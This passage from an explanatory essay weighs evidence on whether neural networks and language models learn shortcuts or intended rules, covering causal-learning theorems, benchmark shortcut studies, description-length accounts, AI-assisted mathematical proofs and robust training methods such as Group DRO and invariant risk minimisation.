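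Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with how researchers measure what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to assess it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Her recommendation leaves open whether a system without built-in structure could pass a good test.

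The causal hierarchy theorem supports only part of the broader claim. It implies that observation needs a supplement, but this could be an experiment, an assumption that engineers build in, or a report of someone else's experiment.

### Experiments in the training data

Language models learn from text, and much of that text reports interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." If the training data includes a paper whose authors set X to 1 and found that Y was 1 in half of the trials, a model can learn from the paper, without running the experiment, that X does not affect Y.

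Pearl argues that a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data, "making no reference to the world outside the data". Other sceptics accept that text contains causal facts but expect models only to recite them. Lampinen and colleagues, responding to Pearl, therefore tested whether a passively trained system could discover causal links that were absent from its training data.

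Their first environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn to see the effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate recordings of the expert, without letting it act. In these recordings D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. The researchers then let the network act in new episodes where D was an important cause of E. It carried out its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied only on correlations.

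In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered in each episode. The network learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

Another experiment resembles the choice between the shape and the pixel. During training, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. Some networks also learned to predict written explanations that mentioned only shape. When the odd colour, shape and texture later belonged to different objects, these networks tended to choose the object with the odd shape. Networks trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

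Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. They described a similar puzzle in words and gave Chinchilla four worked examples, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third property mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

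These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contained interventions and the networks could intervene when tested. Follow-up experiments confirmed that observation alone was not enough during testing. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal systems were small and free of loops, and that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. The experiments refute the claim that a passively trained model can never learn how to investigate causes, but they do not show how often language models do so in practice.

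### What robust and general agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) instead start from a system's abilities and ask what it must have learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they consider an agent that learns how someone has changed its environment and then makes a decision. They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every change of a certain kind, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects its reward. If its choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the lost reward when that loss is small.

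The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that, in the two-variable example, the agent must choose between a sure payment of 0.4 and a ticket that pays 1 if Y = 1. Someone will set X to 1 with probability q, and otherwise set Y to 0. If X causes Y, the ticket is worth 0.9q on average, so an optimal agent switches to it once q passes 0.44. If X does not cause Y, the ticket is worth 0.5q, and the agent switches at 0.8. An observer who varied q could therefore infer the causal effect from the agent's choices alone.

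The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of them. It also covers only decisions that do not themselves affect the environment, such as classification, although Richens and Everitt expect it could extend further. Because the theorem concerns only the information in the agent's decisions, an enormous table listing the best decision after every possible change would also meet its conditions.

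Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Here the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its laws do not change. The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n sub-goals, with a success rate of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

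√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps. The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action reveals which is more achievable. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

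Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The agents had learned from records of randomly chosen actions, which amount to a long series of experiments.

These probabilities cannot answer every causal question. If a state consists of two simultaneous variables, X and Y, almost any transition probabilities are compatible with X causing Y or with Y causing X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in an environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. They also note that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict orbits without a consistent law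 of gravitation. Neither theorem conflicts with this finding, because the network did not have to pursue varied goals or adapt to interventions.

Both sides can cite these theorems. Those who expect ordinary training to produce understanding can point out that any system that becomes robust or general enough must have acquired a causal or predictive model, whatever its design. Their opponents can reply that if robustness requires a causal model, and observations do not determine one, then training on observations cannot guarantee robustness. Richens and Everitt accept this second point. They write that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that the agent cannot learn it if the training data do not determine it. The remaining disagreement is about whether real training data contain enough interventions, and whether real systems are as capable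 as the theorems require.

### Testing language models on causal questions

CLADDER, a program released in 2023, seems to test directly whether language models have learned to reason about causes. It generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal structure, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. Because the program can generate new questions, models cannot simply have memorised them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of 9,866 new questions correctly when allowed to reason first.

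However, the questions contain surface patterns. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, even when the text gives as many as seven probabilities. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as question length, the presence of certain phrases and the order of the probabilities, and it scored 87%.

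They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. This is good evidence that the test rewards something other than formal causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models cannot reason, since a capable model might assume a plausible structure when the question omits it, or guess from general knowledge. These possibilities don't as easily explain why GPT-5.2, which had always answered one question correctly, almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

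The researchers also used CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names.

| Model | CLADDER | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest using surface features | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, without extra training | 63.9% | 50.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on either test. Clarke and colleagues think the leading models probably met CLADDER questions in their training data and learned the patterns. The CounterBench results only partly fit this explanation. The random forest's patterns carried over to CounterBench, so leading models that had learned the same patterns should have scored above chance there too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the models rely on some other combination of features. It is also unclear how well CounterBench measures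 causal reasoning, since a classifier using surface features can score 79.1% on it.

That uncertainty affects how to interpret fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on published CLADDER questions. The models' accuracy on new questions rose from 52–64% to more than 80% after 2,000 examples, and to more than 94% after 16,000. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) improved about as quickly as the largest (32 billion). Clarke and colleagues consider this more typical of learning surface patterns than of learning to reason. They raise the same concern about a 2026 study by Junqi Chen and colleagues, which reported large gains from fine-tuning on artificial causal problems but did not investigate whether the models had learned shortcuts.

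After fine-tuning on 4,000 CLADDER examples, the four models also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The random forest did better than all four, so surface patterns shared by the two tests could account for the whole improvement, even though a gain on an independent test normally suggests general learning.

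## The view that scale makes the rule the best solution

The surface patterns in CLADDER keep working because one program generated all the questions. A model that trains on a large share of what people have written meets much more varied problems, and a pattern that works on some of them fails on others. Supporters of scale therefore expect models to rely less on shortcuts as models and datasets grow.

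### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known historical argument for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper and general methods can use more of it. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer chess researchers were trying to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

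According to Sutton, building knowledge into a system helps at first but later limits it. He argues that the contents of minds, including ideas about space and objects, are too complex to write down, so engineers should build in only the methods that can discover them. Marcus, Lake and Chollet recommend roughly the opposite. Sutton allows some built-in structure, such as the convolution that modern vision networks still use. In the stars and moons experiment, the convolutional network was the one that avoided the location rule.

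The essay is about performance and doesn't discuss shortcuts. Its best examples, such as chess, are unusual because a program can play as many games as its computer allows, and the rules determine who won. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) objects that programs can generate the information they need in games but not in language. Developers can generate more examples of what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries have to keep coming from people.

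Sutton also doubts that language models are a good example of the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says they use massive computation but also have a lot of human knowledge put into them. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

### Prediction as compression

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued more directly in a 2023 interview with Patel that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a model could learn about them by learning to predict text. He expected a good enough model to work out what an exceptionally insightful person would do, even though no such person had written any of its training data. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive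 AI Is Almost Over* describes the wider hope that models would learn increasingly sophisticated heuristics as they grew and, at some scale, learn the process that had created the data.

Sutskever connects understanding with compression, and the link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose two people have the same model and one wants to send the other a text. With a suitable code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 10 bits if p is 1/1,024. The training loss of a language model is the average number of bits per token, up to a constant factor, so lowering the loss shortens the compressed text.

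Suppose a text contains a million sums of two two-digit numbers. The answers lie between 20 and 198, so a model that treats all 179 possibilities as equally likely needs about 7.5 bits for each answer. A model that can narrow the answer down to ten possibilities needs 3.3 bits, and one that can add needs almost none. Over the whole text, a short procedure for addition would therefore save 3.3 million bits compared with estimating to within ten possibilities. A table of all 8,100 sums would also save those bits and take up only about 61,000, but no computer could store such a table for ten-digit numbers.

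Sutton objects that a language model predicts what a person would say, which is different from predicting what would happen. The two overlap when people report what happened. For example, a model can accurately predict the results section of a new scientific paper only if it can predict the results, as with the reported experiments that Lampinen and colleagues discuss.

A harder problem for Sutskever's argument is how accurate the predictions have to be. If a shortcut fails on one token in a billion, replacing it with the rule hardly lowers the loss. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of when such a small gain is enough for a model to learn the rule.

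### How much data it takes to pay for a rule

Marty and colleagues provide such an account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, given the inputs. The description has two parts, the model itself and whatever the model fails to predict. For a predictor p and N training examples, the expected cost is

cost = L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example compared with the best possible prediction from the same input. Some labels are partly random, but encoding that randomness takes the same number of bits for every predictor, so it doesn't affect the choice. L(p) stays fixed as the data grows, while the total number of extra bits grows with the number of examples. A more complex predictor therefore becomes worthwhile only once there are enough examples for the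 bits it saves on them to exceed the additional bits needed to describe it.

Invented numbers for the hospital X-rays illustrate this. A shortcut that recognises the metal token takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per scan. The intended rule, which looks for disease in the lungs, takes 10,000 bits and wastes 0.05. A third predictor looks for disease but also recognises each hospital's equipment and adjusts its answer to that hospital's pneumonia rate. It takes 100,000 bits and wastes 0.01.

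| Number of scans | Shortcut | Intended rule | Rule plus hospital | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,500 | 100,100 | shortcut |
| 100,000 | 31,000 | 15,000 | 101,000 | intended rule |
| 1,000,000 | 301,000 | 60,000 | 110,000 | intended rule |
| 10,000,000 | 3,001,000 | 510,000 | 200,000 | rule plus hospital |

The intended rule takes 9,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits per scan, so it gives a shorter total description above 9,000 / 0.25 = 36,000 scans. The third predictor takes another 90,000 bits to describe and saves another 0.04 bits per scan, so it has the shortest total above 90,000 / 0.04 = 2,250,000 scans. Beyond that point, more scans from the same hospitals make the model worse at a new hospital, because the third predictor's adjustments don't fit there.

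The account therefore only partly supports the view that scale makes the rule the best solution. More data first removes the simple shortcut, as supporters of that view expect, but can later introduce a complex one. The second change happens because the third predictor is better on data from the training hospitals, and the training method selects only for prediction on those data.

Even the first change happens only if the shortcut predicts worse than the rule during training. If the shortcut wasted 0.10 bits per scan instead of 0.30, it would take 180,000 scans before the rule needed fewer bits in total than the shortcut. No number of scans would be enough if the shortcut wasted no more bits than the rule, as in the bright-pixel experiment, where the pixel was as reliable as the shape.

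Earlier training on other data can also change the result. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model with broad earlier training has learned some of the structure that a complex predictor needs, which lowers L. If that reduced L for the intended rule from 10,000 bits to 2,000, the rule would become a better solution than the shortcut after 4,000 scans. This may be the best argument for large general-purpose models, although earlier training could also make the hospital's equipment easier to recognise.

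### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on a network that classified images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or higher. The images were split into two environments. In one, images labelled "low" had green digits and images labelled "high" had red ones. In the other, the colours were reversed.

In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always gave it. Going by colour alone wastes at least 0.81 bits per image. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

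For the second experiment, the researchers used both environments equally, which made colour useless on its own. They also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. But a network that could identify the environment could read the label from the colour without error. The only clue to the environment was a column of black and white pixels at the right edge, which showed one of 50 random patterns specific to that environment, so a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. As the number of training images rose, networks relied increasingly on shape, then switched to the patterns. The memorised patterns would not help in a new environment with different patterns.

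To predict when these changes would happen, the researchers had to measure L. They trained separate networks on data in which they had shuffled every cue except one, and repeated this with more and more images. At each stage they measured how much worse the network did on the next images than a fully trained one, and added up the differences. By this measure, a cue is complex if a network needs many examples to learn it. Because the researchers tested each cue on its own before the cues competed, they avoided the circular definition of "easy" as whatever the network learned.

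The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across experiments that varied the reliability of the cues and the number of patterns. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and kept using shape for longer when there were more patterns to memorise. The formula predicts an abrupt switch, but real networks went through a period of using both cues.

The experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because measuring L requires training a new network many times. The formula has no term for the number of parameters, so a larger network changes the prediction only if it needs more or fewer examples to learn a cue. The experiments are therefore evidence about more data, not bigger models.

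For language models, N is hard to define. They train on trillions of tokens, but a rule for a rare situation saves bits only when that situation comes up. A model could have far more data than it needs to learn the rules of common grammar but far too little to replace a shortcut with a rule in an obscure branch of law. Rogers makes a similar point about the long tail of language, where the training data don't cover many patterns.

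### Two mathematical results from 2026

Sutskever had become more doubtful about scale by November 2025. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that 100 times more scale would not transform everything. He compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

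The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that models can go far beyond the patterns in their data. A model answering an exam question may have seen a similar one or picked up a cue from the wording. An open problem has no published solution to imitate, and a model cannot get credit by guessing the conclusion. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, for example, but nobody had a proof.

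The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Under the hypothesis, all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known set at the negative even numbers. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays very close to a standard estimate.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeros while trying. Claude wrote a paper on the result and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result and its relation to earlier research. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Scientific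 American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem but said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

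The comparison of statements matters because a proof can pass a checker and still prove something easier than intended, which would be the mathematical counterpart of a shortcut. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

There were other successes. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof. In October, OpenAI published another 377 results.

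Surface cues in old texts cannot explain such proofs. A system that got each step right 99% of the time would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row. However, the proofs don't show that the models have one compact rule for mathematics. The Riemann proof itself is not compact. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that mathematicians had verified the proof before anyone could explain it.

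### What reward, search and checkers add

Those who doubt that scale is enough can accept all these results, because the systems' developers also used reward training, which reinforces a model's better attempts. Sutskever said in 2025 that all the companies had teams producing new tasks for this training, and that developers reportedly spent more computation on it than on the initial training to predict text.

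With a checker, a system can also find a correct proof from unreliable guesses. Suppose it proposes the right next step only 1% of the time. Its chance of writing 1,000 correct steps without feedback is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If a checker examines each step and the system tries again after every failure, it needs about 100 attempts per step, or 100,000 in all. The finished proof is equally correct with or without a checker, so its correctness alone is weak evidence of how good the guesses were.

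Checking steps is not enough to find a proof, though, because a valid step may lead nowhere. If a system had two valid choices at each of 30 steps and only one sequence led to the theorem, it would have about a billion sequences to try. Real proofs involve far more choices over far more steps, so a system must have some ability to recognise promising directions. That ability could still consist of many heuristics.

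Alpöge provided some of the direction for the Riemann proof. He began in an easier setting and then steered the search towards one where two ideas might combine, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the work, which took months. Human guidance is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's 377 results because most of them came from a single prompt, but guidance is only one of the things added to scale.

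Sutton's 2025 interview suggests why success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Sutton regards mathematics as closer to planning, because a system can work out the consequences of given assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. Sutton argues that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but that if several solutions fit, nothing in the method favours the one that generalises well. A strict proof checker rejects most of the wrong solutions, whereas many wrong solutions can still fit a collection of X-rays from the same few hospitals.

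The proofs nevertheless fit *The Bitter Lesson* well, because these systems combined search and learning, the two methods that Sutton says can make use of unlimited computation. The proofs are much weaker evidence for the narrower claim that more parameters, data and computation are enough without changing the training method or the kind of data. To test that claim, researchers have to compare models that differ only in scale, on problems where the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

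## The view that data design and training signal decide what is learned

Researchers can also keep a model's size fixed and change what it trains on. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same image network on three versions of Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the background matched the bird in every training image, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. It rose to 73.8% when 5% of the images broke the pattern, and to 91.9% when half of them did.

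Comparisons like this are the best support for the view that developers can train shortcuts away by changing the examples and the training signal. People who hold this view can accept that gradient descent tends to learn easy cues over harder ones. They think this tendency matters mainly when several rules fit the data, and that developers can often rule out the wrong ones.

### Making the cue useless

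The crudest method is to discard data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so a balanced subset contains at most 224 of the 4,795 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on such a subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all the images. So few images may have been enough because networks for this task are usually first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

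Developers can also add edited examples. Vompa and Tammet (2026) did this for logic problems in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Each problem gives some facts, such as A and B, and some rules, such as "if A and B, then C" and "if C, then D". The model must decide whether a certain statement follows. In this example, D follows in two steps. The model is meant to learn to keep applying the rules until the statement appears or nothing new follows.

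Randomly generated problems contain easier cues to the answer. The number of rules correlated with the answer "yes" (0.277) because more rules give more ways to reach the statement. The number of times the statement appeared in the problem correlated more strongly (0.431). A model that answers without writing out the steps could do fairly well by counting.

An earlier attempt to balance such problems matched the two answers by how far a search had to go when working backwards from the statement. But most problems with the answer "no" were still shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a model could use shallowness to predict "no". Vompa and Tammet matched the problems by forward depth instead.

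They then made a near-copy of each problem with the opposite answer. To turn a "yes" into a "no", their program removed rules or facts until the statement no longer followed, then added others to keep the counts similar. To turn a "no" into a "yes", it added one rule that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion. In the edited problems, the number of rules correlated with "yes" at −0.247, so training on them alone would have encouraged the opposite shortcut. In the combined data, the correlation with "yes" was 0.019 for the number of rules and 0.078 for appearances of the statement.

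Near-copies also force a counting rule to use large weights, which standard training penalises. If a linear rule has to output at least +1 for one problem and at most −1 for its near-copy, and the two differ by only 0.01 on the feature it uses, the weight on that feature must be at least 200.

Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer transformers on one kind of randomly generated problem and tested them on a kind with a different structure. When the models also learned to write out the deductions as a separate task, adding the near-copies raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 points on problems no deeper than those in training and by 9.2 points on deeper ones. Without that second task, the changes were −0.6 and +2.2 points. On problems both larger and deeper than those in training, the near-copies raised accuracy by 7.8 points with or without the second task. Vompa and Tammet suggest that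 a model that has lowered its loss entirely through shortcuts may have nothing to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. The written deductions gave it something else to learn from, and they contributed more than the near-copies did on problems within the training depth.

The number of layers also mattered. With all these measures in place, networks with two, four and eight layers scored 67%, 84% and 97% on five-step problems of the kind they had trained on, but only 54%, 58% and 69% on the other kind. Removing a shortcut does not help a network that has too few layers to carry out the intended rule. The method is also hard to apply elsewhere, since Vompa and Tammet found the near-copies difficult to construct even for this simple logic. More complicated combinations of features may still have predicted the answer.

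### Training on the worst group

Developers can leave the data alone and change what counts as a low loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, g for a group and E_g[ℓ] for the average loss in that group. Suppose 95% of the examples have a loss of 0.1 and the conflicting 5% have a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.195. A change that raises the first loss to 0.3 and cuts the second to 0.5 makes the average worse, at 0.31, so ordinary training would reject it. Group DRO would accept it, because the worst loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

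When Sagawa and colleagues applied this to Waterbirds, the benefit depended on preventing the network from memorising the training images.

| Training on Waterbirds | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Ordinary, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until every training image is right | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
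| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

A network that has memorised all its training images has almost no loss in any group, so neither ordinary training nor Group DRO changes it much. With the celebrity photographs, Group DRO made no difference to worst-group accuracy under standard settings. A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every image. Under ordinary training, the resulting errors are concentrated in the rare group, where even training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. The penalty therefore increased reliance on the shortcut under ordinary training and greatly reduced it under Group DRO.

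Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already know the cue and have recorded where it appears.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer takes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. A network that classifies birds by their background may still compute good features for the bird itself. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on images of birds against plain grey. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background had 94% accuracy in its worst group, almost as high as the network trained on balanced data (94.7%).

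They therefore kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% reported for Group DRO. On the celebrity photographs it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. Retraining the last layer takes minutes and needs group labels only for the small set.

Kirichenko and colleagues found further evidence that a network can learn features that do not affect its answers. They repeated Shah and colleagues' digit-and-photograph experiment and also tried easier pictures. When the digit always predicted the answer, the networks again relied on it entirely. Yet a new last layer could often identify the ignored picture from the networks' features. This worked less well for cars and trucks when the digit was a perfect cue, but accuracy on them came close to the best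 possible when 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

Reweighting has limits. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard image network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found a similar gain on Waterbirds, from 72.86% to 92.55%. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches were the cue, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. According to the study, a better worst-group score may not mean that the network has stopped using every unwanted feature.

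### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation is meant to need no labels for the cue, only data from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the animal's shape indicates a cow equally well in both. Engineers usually mix the photographs together, which discards this information.

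Their numerical example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. X₂ predicts Y more accurately than X₁ does in these data, but if someone set X₂ to a million, the prediction from both variables would put Y above 900,000 even though Y had not changed.

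The method therefore looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Since that is hard to compute, Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation that minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1.

Here R_e is the loss in environment e, Φ is the network's output, and w multiplies that output. If making the output slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. λ sets the size of the penalty.

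Researchers commonly test the method on coloured digits like those of Marty and colleagues. In the version that *Fishr* (2021) describes, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicts 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A network that relies on colour is therefore about 85% accurate in training, better than one that relies on shape, but it fails badly in the test. For the original experiment, the researchers chose a λ of about 91,000 and the other settings from 50 random combinations.

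### The setback of fair tuning

Such choices mattered a great deal. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight special methods on seven image collections, each divided into environments. They hid one environment at a time for testing. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They also compared three ways of choosing the best combination. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments.

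| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all collections | Best special method, all collections | Ordinary, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the hidden environment | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

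No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also outperformed earlier published results for special methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to larger networks, random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and add that other methods might improve with the same care.

Invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage on coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the hidden environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives a likely reason. If the images used to choose settings contain the same spurious correlation as the training images, the wrong network scores higher. On coloured digits, a network that relies on colour scores about 85% on images held out from the training data, while one that relies on shape scores at most 75%, so a developer would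 discard the better network. A developer with images that break the correlation can avoid this mistake, but could also simply train on them, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend.

The comparison does not overturn the Waterbirds results. The version of Group DRO that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested received only the environment each image came from, while on Waterbirds it received information about which images contradicted the cue. Most of their collections also test other changes, such as from photographs to cartoons, and they themselves question why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons.

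Later work found problems with the approximation as well as the tuning. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) varied the coloured digits and found that the approximation could miss the stable cue, most clearly when colour was stable and shape was not. Group DRO's advantage may come more from how the network uses its features than from the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO.

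Gains credited to a special training method can come from better data. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers on three artificial tasks in which 70% of the training answers followed a shortcut rule. When the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, ordinary training scored 19.4%, invariant risk minimisation 34.4%, Group DRO 36.0% and their own method 87.9%. Their method also computed gradients on 500 further examples whose answers all followed the true rule, and used these gradients to decide which training examples to trust. They did not report results for simply training on those 500 examples, so most of the gain could come from the data.

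### Other ways to train on the same data

Some researchers hoped that generative classifiers would avoid shortcuts. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Because it models the whole text, it might seem less likely to depend on one cue.

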